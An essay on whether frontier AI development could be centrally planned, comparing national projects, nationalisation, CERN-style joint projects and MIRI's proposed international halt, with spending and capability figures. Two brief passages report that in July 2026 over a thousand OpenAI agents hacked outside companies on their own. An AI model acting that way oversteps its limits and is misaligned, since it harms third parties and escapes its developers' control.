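# Can frontier AI development be centrally planned?

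## What central planning means, and how frontier AI is built today

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Rival private companies, mostly in the United States and China, build these models, and each company decides what to train next and when to release it. Several want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does nearly all cognitive work at least as well as people. Some also talk about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human in nearly every field. In the quarterly results that Meta (2026) published in October, its founder, Mark Zuckerberg, described the goal as "personal superintelligence for everyone". Some writers and officials think work with such aims needs public direction, and they most often cite two American programmes of the last century as precedents.

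The Manhattan Project, commanded by the army general Leslie Groves, built the first atomic bombs between 1942 and 1945. It cost about $2 billion at the time. Its managers took a parallel approach, pursuing several solutions to the same task at once because nobody could tell which would work.

Apollo was the NASA programme that landed astronauts on the Moon in 1969, eight years after President Kennedy set the goal and a deadline. It cost about $25 billion in the dollars of the time and employed several hundred thousand people, most of whom worked for private contractors.

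Both programmes had a plan, meaning a stated goal with tasks and money assigned to it. Both had a chain of command, in which people at each level could give binding orders to the level below. And in both, somebody at the centre was responsible for the risks of the whole undertaking and could delay the work. For AI, those risks include misuse, theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who copies them has the model) and failures of alignment, the effort to make an AI system pursue what its developers intend. Any of these three features can exist without the others. For example, a regulator might manage risk for a whole industry without planning anything, and a government might command every AI laboratory in the country without having a worthwhile plan.

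### Planning a project and planning an economy

"Central planning" usually brings to mind the Soviet Union, where a state committee set output targets for whole industries and the state fixed most prices. Ludwig von Mises and Friedrich Hayek made the classic objection that no office can gather the scattered knowledge about wants and costs that market prices convey. Central planning can also apply on a much smaller scale, to a single project. One authority sets the goal, divides the work, allots the resources and decides when to continue or stop, while the project buys what it needs from an economy that otherwise runs as before. The Manhattan Project worked this way. The chemical company DuPont built and ran its plutonium reactors, and Tong's Reuters report, *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*, describes the project as a large-scale collaboration between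 government and the private sector.

Hayek's objection therefore does not settle whether a government could plan frontier AI, but it is still relevant. The head of a project also has to choose with partial knowledge, and frontier AI now uses so much money, so many chips and so much electricity that a plan for it would extend into several other industries.

### A ladder of centralisation

Between open rivalry and a single state programme lie several intermediate arrangements. The list runs from the least central to the most.

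1. Free competition: each company decides what to train and release, under ordinary law alone.
2. Disclosure rules: companies still decide, but must report their safety plans, test results or accidents.
3. Common limits: rules or agreements bind separate developers without merging them.
4. Government approval of models: a company needs permission before it trains or releases a powerful model.
5. State ownership shares: a government owns part of the companies and votes as a shareholder.
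6. One national project: a single government directs one frontier programme, which replaces or absorbs the private ones.
7. One joint project: several governments run one frontier programme together.

Only the last two amount to central planning as defined above. Under an approval regime, a company would typically have to present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated next step. An official could refuse approval but would not choose what the company builds. State ownership is the hardest to place in the order, because a government with a five per cent stake has less say than a licensing office, while one with a majority has more. The order also doesn't show how difficult each option would be to achieve. Common limits that bind both the United States and China might well be harder to obtain than a national project in either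 country.

Real proposals cover most of this range. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. The proposals it lists include an oversight body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, a government-led effort like the Manhattan Project, and a research system modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory that many states fund jointly. The European Union's AI Act grew out of product-safety law instead, and combines disclosure rules with common limits.

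Critics of the nuclear comparison object that AI is a general-purpose technology with uses across the economy, that it is digital and hard to detect, and that companies do much of the research. Hatz accepts these differences but defends the comparison, arguing that it is useful to learn why a nuclear policy would fail for AI. That is a fair reason to study the nuclear precedents, but it doesn't support copying them.

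### Who builds frontier AI, and what they spend

The leading American developers are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Meta and xAI, which is part of SpaceX, also compete. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three American champions with a changing group of dozens of developers in China. The better-known Chinese developers are DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (the Kimi models), Z.AI, also called Zhipu (GLM), and the internet companies Alibaba (Qwen), ByteDance (Doubao) and Tencent.

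Most of the money goes on compute, the processing power used to train and run AI models. The nearest public measure is capital spending, which covers data centres and chips but also other long-lived assets, such as Amazon's warehouses. Meta publishes its own forecast. The figures below for Amazon and Alphabet, Google's parent, come from The Business Times article *Big Tech’s US$750 billion AI bet collides with slowing growth* (2026), except for the lower end for Alphabet. That number and the Microsoft figure come from Fitzgerald's (2026) tally, *Follow the CAPEX*. The figure for SpaceX's plan comes from the Financial Times, as cited by Finance.ua in *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*.

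| Company | Capital spending | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | about $220 billion | 2026, forecast |
| Alphabet (Google) | $195–205 billion | 2026, forecast |
| Microsoft | about $170 billion | 2026, forecast |
| Meta | $135–145 billion | 2026, forecast |
| SpaceX (xAI) | $88 billion | 2026, plan |
| ByteDance | $30–70 billion | 2026, press reports |
| Alibaba | 126 billion yuan (about $18 billion) | year to March 2026 |
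| Tencent | 79 billion yuan (about $11 billion) | 2025 |

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together expect to spend $720–740 billion in 2026. That is roughly three times what they spent two years earlier, according to New York Times figures in International Business Times' *Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle* (2026). The 2026 figure also exceeds the total cost of the Manhattan Project and Apollo combined, even after adjusting for inflation. Murugaboopathy (2026), in *Big Tech returns smallest share of cash to shareholders in 15 years*, found that capital spending by these four companies and the cloud company Oracle doubled to $556.9 billion in the first nine months of the year. That was more than the $542.9 billion in cash their businesses generated, the first such shortfall in records going back to 2011.

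Chinese spending is smaller and less certain. The high figure for ByteDance comes from The Straits Times' *TikTok owner ByteDance said to weigh spending as much as $89 billion* (2026), whose title gives the amount in Singapore dollars. People familiar with the company's discussions called the number preliminary. The low figure comes from the South China Morning Post, as reported in The Decoder's *ByteDance plans over $30 billion for AI expansion*. Alibaba and Tencent are increasing their spending faster. Tencent alone spent 81.4 billion yuan in the third quarter of 2026, more than in all of 2025, as City News Service reported in *As the Cost of Building AI Soars* (2026). Alibaba spent 50.5 billion yuan, which brought the two companies' total for the quarter to about $19 billion, compared with more than $210 billion for the four American companies. An analyst quoted in The Straits Times thinks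 the real gap is narrower because data centres cost much less to build in China.

These totals are a poor guide to Anthropic and OpenAI, which rent much of their compute from others. Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing put its compute bill at $8.9 billion for the first half of 2026, and less than a third of that went on serving customers, as Tom's Hardware noted in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). Training, research and the company's own use of its models took most of the rest. An amended filing lists far larger future obligations of $900.9 billion in purchases and leases, mostly for computing, with $70.7 billion due within twelve months, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

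Anthropic gets its compute from competitors. Its suppliers include Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and between May and October 2026 it agreed to take up to $120.5 billion worth from SpaceX through 2029 (UA.News, *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*, 2026). Anyone who wanted to merge the developers into one programme, or to regulate them one by one, would have to deal with these contracts. Adding Anthropic's bill to Google's or Amazon's capital spending would also count some of the same hardware twice.

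### How close the leaders are

Measures of the gap between American and Chinese AI differ. On the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 in late November 2026 and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, in Tom's Hardware, reports those scores and places practically every Western frontier developer between the two. It also cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the Chinese model GLM 5.3 trails Claude Opus 5.5 by six to seven months, and suggests that the Chinese lag could grow to nine months.

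Eight weeks earlier, Bloomberg Intelligence had put the lag at only 3 per cent, down from 15 per cent earlier in the year, according to *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (The Business Times, 2026). That figure comes from one benchmark, LiveBench, on which DeepSeek's best model scored 81.1 and Anthropic's scored 83.4. Only three of the top fifteen models on it were Chinese. American companies released stronger models in the following weeks, and Artificial Analysis changed its method, so the two results contradict each other less than they seem to.

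For planning, a gap in months is more useful than a gap in points because it bears directly on the safety lead, the time a leading developer can spend on safety before a rival catches up. If the estimates of six to nine months are about right, the United States as a whole could spend at most that long on safety without losing first place. A single American company has less time because its nearest rivals are other American companies.

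### No authority over the whole

Each developer has its own plan and chain of command, headed by a chief executive. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) compares the position of chief executives such as Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic with the American president's sole authority to launch nuclear weapons. The harm from releasing a model would come later and less directly, through people who misuse it, but in both cases one person makes a decision that could injure millions. There is no level of command above the companies. An article in Mint calls AI and the bomb "polar opposites" because the US government started the atomic project, oversaw all of it and understood the science it was paying for.

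Governments put pressure on AI developers, sometimes heavily. In autumn 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on Chinese firms that rent advanced Nvidia chips in foreign data centres. Z.AI fell behind schedule on its next flagship model, and Moonshot AI warned that the gap between its major releases could grow from six months to more than a year, according to Reuters reporting in Hindustan Times' *Tencent, Alibaba, ByteDance shift AI chip spending to Chinese alternatives* (2026). Beijing presses its companies to buy Chinese chips. Such measures affect what developers can obtain, but they don't determine what developers build or divide the work among rivals. Even in China, which has a long tradition of state plans, more than 1,100 large language models compete in what Bloomberg Intelligence calls a brutal price war.

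The stock market is the nearest thing to an allocator of resources. Alphabet lost almost $500 billion in value on one day in October after it reported slower advertising growth and kept its spending forecast unchanged. Investors can make AI spending more expensive this way, but they judge it by expected profit, and nobody has made them responsible for managing catastrophic risk.

### How the question arose

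The present debate began in June 2024, when Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, an essay predicting that the US government would end up running a project to build superintelligence. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI first, though Tong noted that it offered no specific investment strategies. In February 2025 the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2", but he was describing a race that private companies were already running, not committing the government to take it over. By autumn 2026 part of the debate had turned from how to go faster to how to slow down. Gibbons argued in September for giving the US government time to deal with the threats from advanced AI. Amodei argued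 for slowing down in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, but said democracies could slow only by as much as their lead over China allowed. For *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how large that lead would have to be, and none of them had a clear answer.

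## The case for one national project

Leopold Aschenbrenner makes the fullest case for a national project in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He expects superintelligence by about 2030. He thinks it would probably make the entire American arsenal obsolete by the early 2030s, and that a lead of a few months could decide a war. He therefore considers building it a defence programme, regardless of who pays the researchers.

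Aschenbrenner also thinks a private company probably cannot protect the weights of a superintelligent model once Chinese intelligence makes stealing them its top priority. He considers this almost enough reason for a state project. If China steals the weights, the United States loses its lead, and an American company's safety precautions no longer help much, because the outcome also depends on how careful China is.

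Aschenbrenner's safety argument is mainly about time. A company that pauses alone to work on safety loses its lead, so Western developers would have to pause together. He doubts that regulation could arrange this, because he expects the situation in the decisive year to change from week to week, more like a war than a licensing process. He imagines officials considering a three-month delay to the next training run after ambiguous results from alignment tests, then learning that China has stolen the weights and is racing ahead. He wants a chain of command that can decide whether to delay in such a situation.

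Aschenbrenner also objects to leaving superintelligence to a chief executive. Democracies put their armed forces under elected governments, and he expects superintelligence to be the most powerful weapon, at least at first. Laws, courts and officers who refuse illegal orders have long restrained governments. He writes that the special governance structures of AI companies collapsed at their first test. This is presumably a reference to OpenAI, whose board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023 and soon had to take him back. Aschenbrenner admits he is not confident that a government project would be competent, but he thinks start-ups would be worse.

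These arguments don't all lead to a merger. A government could require guards and staff vetting at each company, and a law could give the president the final say over releases without merging the companies. Addressing the safety concern would take more, because rivals would have to stop racing each other. A merger is the most direct way to achieve that, though binding rules might also work.

Aschenbrenner expects the leading companies to merge "voluntarily" (the quotation marks are his) rather than be nationalised in the conventional way, much as AI companies "voluntarily" made commitments to the White House in 2023. The result might be a joint venture between the government, the AI developers and the big cloud companies, with a relationship to the Pentagon like that of Boeing or Lockheed Martin. Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars. He suggests that the Senate confirm the key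 officials, since the Manhattan Project was kept secret even from the vice-president. After the dangerous period, companies would be free to develop civilian uses, as Boeing went from building bombers to building the 707 airliner.

### The Commission's recommendation

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission made a similar proposal in its work on rivalry with China. The first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) was a Manhattan Project-like programme "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. All twelve commissioners voted for the report.

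The Commission asked Congress to give the executive branch "broad multiyear contracting authority", with funding to match, so that it could sign long contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also asked Congress to order the secretary of defense to give a "DX Rating" to items the AI industry needs. Suppliers must fill DX-rated orders before others. The recommendation does not specify a budget, a site, who would run the programme or what would happen to the companies' own plans.

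The Commission argued that a country with an early lead in a key technology shifts the balance of power in its favour and profits for decades. Its findings on AI were less alarming than its recommendation. It found that the United States led in AI models and total compute and, with its allies, had an advantage in advanced chips, while China was progressing rapidly but with "mixed success". One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, told Tong that China was racing towards AGI, but the report contains no evidence of such a race. The policy newsletter Hyperdimensional found the term AGI nowhere in the report's nearly 800 pages outside the recommendation, and guessed that the recommendation was a trial balloon. The Commission also listed "inefficiencies inherent in its state-directed innovation system" among China's handicaps, which is in tension with proposing a state-directed programme for the United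 States.

Later official work describes a different Chinese strategy. According to the USCC research paper *Two Loops* (2026), China combines open models, whose weights anyone can download, with the data its factories generate as they use AI, and may gain an advantage this way despite limits on training compute. In a joint report published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) in November 2026, two House chairmen called the spread of open-weight models a deliberate effort to make other countries dependent on China. They want American alternatives and stronger defences. The Commission's own priorities have also changed. The AI measures that Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026) lists from the Commission's latest annual report are security reviews of Chinese models in sensitive uses and new conditions on chip exports. The list does not include an AGI project.

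China could be pursuing AGI at the same time, and a country that leads in open models may still fear a rival's breakthrough. But a closed American crash programme would do little about the cheap Chinese models that American companies already use.

### What the project would contain

Neither proposal includes an organisation chart. In Aschenbrenner's, which is more specific about staffing, a core team of a few hundred researchers from the leading companies would move to a secure location. Their companies have different technical approaches to AGI, so the project's head would have to choose one approach or fund several in parallel. Many of the researchers are not American citizens. Hyperdimensional asked in 2024 whether non-citizens could work on a national project, and neither the Commission nor Aschenbrenner had answered. Excluding them might drive some of the best to competitors abroad.

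The project would also pool compute. Aschenbrenner wants to "use every GPU we can find" (the chips that train and run AI models) and expects a single cluster costing a trillion dollars. The Commission's priority rating would partly achieve this without letting the government confiscate anything. As Hyperdimensional explained, it would put the government first in line for every GPU that Nvidia sells, for capacity in existing American data centres, and for electrical transformers.

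Security would change daily life for the staff. *Situational Awareness* describes extreme vetting, constant monitoring, work in rooms designed for classified material and less freedom to leave. The government would guard the data centres against sabotage or attack, and all the large ones would be in the United States. Aschenbrenner concedes that a secure facility would lack the comforts AI researchers are used to.

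Aschenbrenner wants a regime that stops hostile states and terrorist groups from using superintelligence to build weapons, and he would tolerate open models that lag the frontier by a couple of years. He does not say that American companies outside the project must stop training frontier models, but his argument seems to require it, because an independent company at the frontier would be an easier target for spies and would restart the race that the merger had ended. A formal ban may be unnecessary if the project takes most of the chips, since a priority rating puts its orders ahead of every other buyer's. That would also leave fewer chips for universities and ordinary businesses whose work poses no such danger.

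### Ownership for accountability

Some supporters of nationalisation care more about taking AI out of private hands than about winning a race. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Spencer Ackerman (2026) calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that can't stay in the hands of oligarchs. His first example is a bill drafted by Anthropic that, by his account, would let regulators block a model only if it threatened to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause $1 billion of damage. He also cites Evan Hubinger, a senior Anthropic researcher who puts the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10 per cent and still works on AI. The public cannot see inside the companies, so it cannot tell whether they are building something that dangerous or exaggerating to impress investors.

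Readers took the column for a bailout plan. Ackerman denied this in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), a longer version that says the owners should get nothing. He calls nationalisation a "sovereignty question" and wants to use the Defense Production Act, which is also the basis for the Commission's priority rating. He also objects to the AI industry embedding itself in the "Security State", which is roughly where Aschenbrenner wants it to be.

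Other writers in this group differ over how public control should work. Senator Bernie Sanders, in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, would give the government half the shares, with votes and board seats. Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, would have the government take over the companies if they fail in the market, then align their models with democratic values rather than profit. Peter Dorman, in Jacobin's *Put AI Under Social Ownership for Social Purposes* (2026), prefers several trusts, each bound to its own public purpose, to a state monopoly. Jacobin's *Don't Just Nationalize AI. Democratize It* (2026) also considers a state monopoly inadequate, because elites can keep control of a publicly owned technology. It treats workers whose jobs are at risk as perhaps the largest stakeholders.

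The table compares the projects the two groups would probably design. The right-hand column combines several proposals, and its entries on secrecy and pace are inferred from those proposals' arguments.

| Design choice | Project for national security | Project for public accountability |
|---|---|---|
| Main aim | Reach superintelligence before China, with time for safety | Take control of AI away from private owners |
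| Who is in charge | Federal officials whom the Senate confirms | Elected representatives, workers or public trusts |
| Existing owners | Become partners or contractors | Lose half their equity (Sanders) or all of it, unpaid (Ackerman) |
| Secrecy | Vetted staff at closed sites | Enough openness for the public to judge the risks |
| Pace | Fast, with pauses that the lead allows | No need to beat a rival |

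Secrecy would probably cause the worst conflict. Publishing a model's test results and weaknesses would help citizens hold the project to account, but it would also help foreign spies decide what to steal. The nuclear weapons programme prioritised secrecy, so a project modelled on it could end private control without giving the public much more information than it has now.

### Is a national project inevitable?

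Aschenbrenner presents all this chiefly as a forecast, calling his main claim "not normative, but descriptive". Its premises are that growing investment and better algorithms will soon produce AGI, and that AGI will be decisive in war. Once officials grasp this, he expects them to act as they did in the Covid pandemic, when Congress appropriated trillions of dollars within weeks. He would not be surprised by a slow start. Early in the atomic programme, the physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for $6,000, and the full-scale effort began only in December 1941. *Situational Awareness* predicts that the mood in Washington will change around 2026 or 2027, and that the project will start between late 2026 and 2028.

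One reply is that both premises are true but the conclusion doesn't follow. Hyperdimensional compares AI to electricity and computers. Electricity also transformed war, since every tank and missile depends on it, but no country ran a Manhattan Project for electricity. Governments normally leave most of a military supply chain open and private, and guard only the last few steps. A rival with abundant electricity and good jet engines still can't build a B-2 bomber without the blueprints and the right engineers. The state controls an unusually large share of the supply chain for nuclear weapons. If AI is useful to armed forces only when combined with secret data and equipment, they can guard the data and equipment and buy the AI from private suppliers.

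The case for one national project depends a good deal on how close a model is to being a weapon once it is trained. In 2024 models needed a lot of extra software before they could do much alone, which favoured the comparison with electricity, but that comparison is weaker now. In July 2026 more than a thousand OpenAI agents hacked outside companies on their own, as Townhall's *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026) recounts. A system that can do this needs little secret military engineering to become dangerous. Unlike a power station, a model can also be stolen by copying its weights.

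The comparison with the bomb has weakened too. The United States had nuclear weapons to itself for four years. If China trails by only six to nine months in AI, and its developers give away strong models, keeping American research secret would delay rivals for much less time. Secrecy could still protect the newest systems, but the state would be guarding only a short lead.

Events since 2024 have partly followed Aschenbrenner's forecast. He named autonomous hacking as one of the demonstrations that might frighten Washington, and it did lead the president to get involved. According to Townhall, more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers signed a letter calling for a slower pace, and President Trump then summoned company leaders to the White House. Each developer agreed there to admit outside evaluators to its own laboratories, but the companies did not agree to merge.

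Several developers committed $2.4 billion worth of compute to the Genesis Mission, the government's programme for using AI in science. That is about a third of one per cent of what Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together expect to invest this year. *AI is Trump's Manhattan Project* (Malmgren, 2026) places the programme in the tradition of the atomic bomb project, but the programme leaves frontier development with the companies. Aschenbrenner had expected Congress to pay for the chips and power, but private investors have paid instead, which removes one practical reason for a government takeover.

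Industry leaders nevertheless take the prospect seriously. In March 2026, Altman said it "might be better" if AGI were a government project, though he thought this unlikely on the current trajectory (Futurism, *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry*). In June, Fortune (2026) quoted Alex Karp, head of the software company Palantir, as saying that those who want to nationalise the developers had momentum. But the debate that month was about government stakes in the companies. *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’* (Ma, 2026) described Trump as considering such stakes while his former adviser David Sacks warned against nationalisation.

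Aschenbrenner also thought that the discovery of Chinese spying inside American AI companies might trigger the project. The House Homeland Security Committee report comes fairly close to such a discovery, since it attributes much of China's apparent progress to capabilities extracted from American models. Extraction is not the same as stealing weights, however. The chairmen propose to punish extraction, share information about threats and work with allies, while leaving the companies separate.

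Part of Aschenbrenner's forecast is too vague to be proven wrong. He writes that the security state will get heavily involved "in one form or another", and he would accept a relationship like the Pentagon's with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, which compete for contracts. If the government became the main customer of several rival AI developers, he could reasonably say he had been right, even though there would be no single plan for frontier AI. The deadline for his more specific prediction, of merged laboratories and a core team at a secure site, is 2028.

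## The case for one project, or one halt, shared by several countries

A national project might stop American companies from racing one another, but the United States would still be racing China, and most other countries would depend on whichever of them won. Some people therefore want several governments to build frontier AI together, or to jointly halt its development. A joint project is usually called a "CERN for AI", after the European physics laboratory founded near Geneva in 1954.

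People use "CERN for AI" to describe quite different projects, and may support one either to slow the AI race or to enter it. The Simon Institute, a think tank in Geneva, catalogued 14 prominent proposals and 3 existing projects under that label. Some would build frontier models jointly. Others would test models for safety, give the public a counterweight to commercial developers, or get Europe enough compute to compete with American firms.

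A joint safety laboratory is the most modest version. The computer scientist Gary Marcus, who first proposed a CERN for AI in 2017, favours one devoted to safety. Chatham House, a London think tank, thinks such a laboratory could supply tools such as shared benchmarks and auditing software, which companies have little reason to pay for. But it probably wouldn't have the most capable models. It would depend on companies to give its researchers access, would learn of new dangers late, and might struggle to recruit people who want to work at the frontier. It also wouldn't decide what anybody builds, so it isn't a form of central planning.

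### Three designs for building together

Three proposals describe a joint AI project in some detail. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes a partnership of the United States, its allies and Western companies. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) is a European plan written for the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank. *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, by Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, sketches a civilian project that would pool the work of many countries and companies.

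| | Belfield | Petropoulos and colleagues | Brundage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | United States, allied democracies, leading Western companies | EU and EEA states, Britain, Switzerland and Canada; others as partial members | United States, close allies and chip-making countries first; eventually every country |
| Funding | Governments, companies and investors share costs that could reach hundreds of billions of dollars | €30–35 billion over three years from the EU, member states and private partners | No budget; companies commit a growing share of their compute |
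| Voting | US government decides after notifying or consulting the rest | Supermajority for major decisions, with votes partly weighted by investment | Mostly open; wide consent for the gravest decisions |
| Security | US agencies guard clusters on American soil | Two tiers, with sensitive work in closed teams | Top-level protection of weights before members pool capabilities |
| Who may use the results | Users or licensed bodies in member countries | Everyone at first; only licensed firms or remote users once models become dangerous | The whole world, often through weaker versions |

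Belfield's partnership is the last of four proposed institutions. National rules would first require developers to assess the risks of very large training runs and perhaps to get approval for them. An International AI Agency would then check the national regimes, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks nuclear sites. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, countries without a certified regime could not import advanced chips. Access to chips is the reward for taking part at every stage.

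The partnership would start with a pilot model and commit money to one generation of models at a time. If it went well, chip makers could sell their newest chips to the partnership first, or only to the partnership. Private developers could join, build smaller models or adapt the partnership's models. Belfield stresses that this would involve no ban, but it would affect a company that wanted to stay at the frontier in much the same way as a ban.

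He compares private, national and allied projects on seven criteria. He ranks the allied project first on legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding hostile races and resisting misuse, second on security, behind a national project, and last on feasibility. One of his reasons is that a president would find it harder to plan a surprise attack if several allies and companies had to know about it, so China would have less reason to fear one.

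The high score for legitimacy is hard to reconcile with the decision rule. Belfield considers consensus, majority votes and votes weighted by contribution, but expects Washington to reject them all because they risk deadlock or the United States being outvoted. Allies could complain or leave. Leaving would be a weak threat once the clusters were in the United States under American guard, unless the ally supplied something the project still needed, such as Dutch chip-making machines.

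His argument from cost is also weaker now. In 2024, a cluster costing hundreds of billions of dollars looked like "betting the company", which was a reason for governments to pool money. The biggest companies now spend on that scale without public money, so control is the stronger reason for a joint project.

The European plan has a more conventional international structure. A board of national representatives would set strategy, while an executive director ran daily operations without political interference. Programme leaders under the director would have wide freedom to hire and award grants, an arrangement borrowed from DARPA, the American defence research agency. Petropoulos and colleagues would found the institution as a Joint Undertaking, a legal form in EU law for public-private research. EuroHPC, the EU's supercomputing body, started work as a Joint Undertaking ten months after it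 was proposed, but later had only 36 staff and trouble finding specialists.

About €25 billion of the budget would go on data centres. The Centre for Future Generations' *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI* estimates that competing with the leading companies by 2026 would take some 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 superchips at no more than five sites. Spread over three years, the whole budget would be slightly more per year than Tencent spent in 2025. Petropoulos and colleagues reasonably cited DeepSeek as proof that the richest developer does not always win. But DeepSeek and the other Chinese developers have stayed some months behind the leading companies, and a European institution with similar money would probably be about as far behind.

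The plan also leaves every existing developer in place and gives no one authority over them. A European institution might make models that hospitals and governments trust more, and a competitor tired of racing might copy its safety rules, but it would still add another frontier developer to a race that already has many.

Brundage's design would change more, because it would merge the leading efforts. He argues that the best security engineer and the best safety researcher each help only one company today, and perhaps not the one with the most dangerous model. A merger would let their staff check one another's work and give the combined project a long enough lead to slow down when a safety problem appeared.

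Under his plan, members would first build chips and data centres that even a hostile state could not steal from. Security comes first because pooling secrets without it would mostly help thieves. Members would then work together on safety and agree how much risk to accept before combining their computing power and secret methods to train far more capable models. Finally, they would distribute the benefits.

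Companies could start with small commitments so that none has to risk much on trust. One might commit 1 per cent of its compute, a second would match it, the first would go to 3 per cent, and so on. They could also sign contracts that take effect only once enough others have signed.

Brundage wants to put the capabilities in one place but spread power over them widely. He suggests that a broad range of members approve the gravest decisions, and that randomly chosen people make some of them because they have no company or country to favour. He also recognises that a country with its own secret project could vote for delay while it caught up. His sketch leaves military uses and commercial rights unsettled, and governments and companies would probably bargain hardest over those two subjects.

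### A sole right to train, or a halt

All three designs could leave a capable rival outside. Brundage accepts that outsiders would limit how long his project could pause. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a stricter design, the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC). Only MAGIC could train models above a set limit, and states would make it illegal for anyone else to do so. Companies could still make smaller models and applications. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) set out a draft moratorium that borrowed from the treaties on nuclear proliferation and chemical weapons.

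An exclusive body could spend as long on safety as its members wanted, because nobody could lawfully overtake it. It would also have a monopoly on perhaps the most valuable technology, and every state able to train a large model, including China, would have to obey it. At least one industry leader, Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis, likes the general idea. He said at Davos in January 2026 that he would support a pause if every major company joined, and that he had always hoped developers would collaborate scientifically as AGI approached, according to New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026).

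The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, goes further. Its governance team thinks no company, government or group of governments yet knows how to build superintelligence without a serious risk of human extinction. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) compares four possible futures by the danger of losing control of AI, misuse, war and lasting tyranny. It rates a US national project high on every danger except misuse, and an international halt low on every danger except tyranny, which it rates medium. The ratings are Barnett and Scher's own judgements, and the low danger ratings for a halt seem to assume that governments can enforce it.

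Few governments want a halt now, so Barnett and Scher ask them to build an "Off Switch", meaning the laws, institutions and technical means to stop dangerous projects everywhere if they later decide to. A government could support this without sharing MIRI's estimate of the risk.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty for the halt. The treaty would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ operations (the arithmetic steps that chips perform during training) and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Training DeepSeek-R1, a model that anyone can download, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so the ban would cover new models trained on the same scale as one already available.

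A council with the United States and China as its first members would govern the agreement. States would track down existing chips, follow new ones from the factory and let inspectors into data centres. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. Members would start with sanctions against countries that refused, and could go on to disrupt projects by other means.

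The agreement would also restrict research, which Scher and colleagues admit is normally a bad idea. They propose it because better methods have cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, a level of ability that takes 10²⁴ operations to reach today would take less than 10²² after a little over four years, which is below the threshold for monitoring. After ten years it would take about one sixty-thousandth of the original amount. A limit on computing power alone would therefore provide years rather than the decades that MIRI thinks alignment may need.

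Scher and colleagues would lift the halt once alignment research had succeeded for years and experts agreed that its methods would work on superintelligence. Another condition might be a cautious development project under worldwide monitoring. A halt could thus lead to a joint project, and Barnett and Scher also leave that possibility open.

A weakness of the draft is its timing. It controls training and mostly leaves existing models in use, because it was meant to stop development before anyone had trained a model that could do catastrophic harm. The draft acknowledges that after that point governments would also have to police how models are used, which is far more intrusive. The OpenAI agents that hacked outside companies in July 2026 did not cause a catastrophe, but the hacks suggest that controlling training may soon not be enough.

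### CERN, ITER and the Baruch Plan

CERN is the most successful of the precedents. Its founding treaty made it an intergovernmental organisation with legal immunities, and governments fund it directly. Chatham House argues that this makes it less exposed to political pressure than a national laboratory would be. Petropoulos and colleagues say that members commit to at least seven years of funding, so CERN can plan a machine that takes a decade to build.

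Each member state sends two delegates to CERN's council, one for its government and one for its scientists, but has only one vote. Decisions normally need a simple majority, so a single member such as Germany can't veto a project that most members support. Because the scientists have their own delegates, ministers can't easily ignore the people who will use CERN's machines.

CERN's subject, particle physics, also made cooperation easier. A large accelerator cost more than any one European country wanted to pay, and members could approve each new machine separately, after seeing what the last one had achieved. The results had little military or commercial value, so members were willing to publish them. National interest also played a part, since the founders hoped to stop scientists leaving for America. Frontier AI has the same high costs and brain drain, but private companies are already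 paying for the machines. An AI project could easily copy CERN's voting rules, but it would struggle to be as open because its results are worth stealing.

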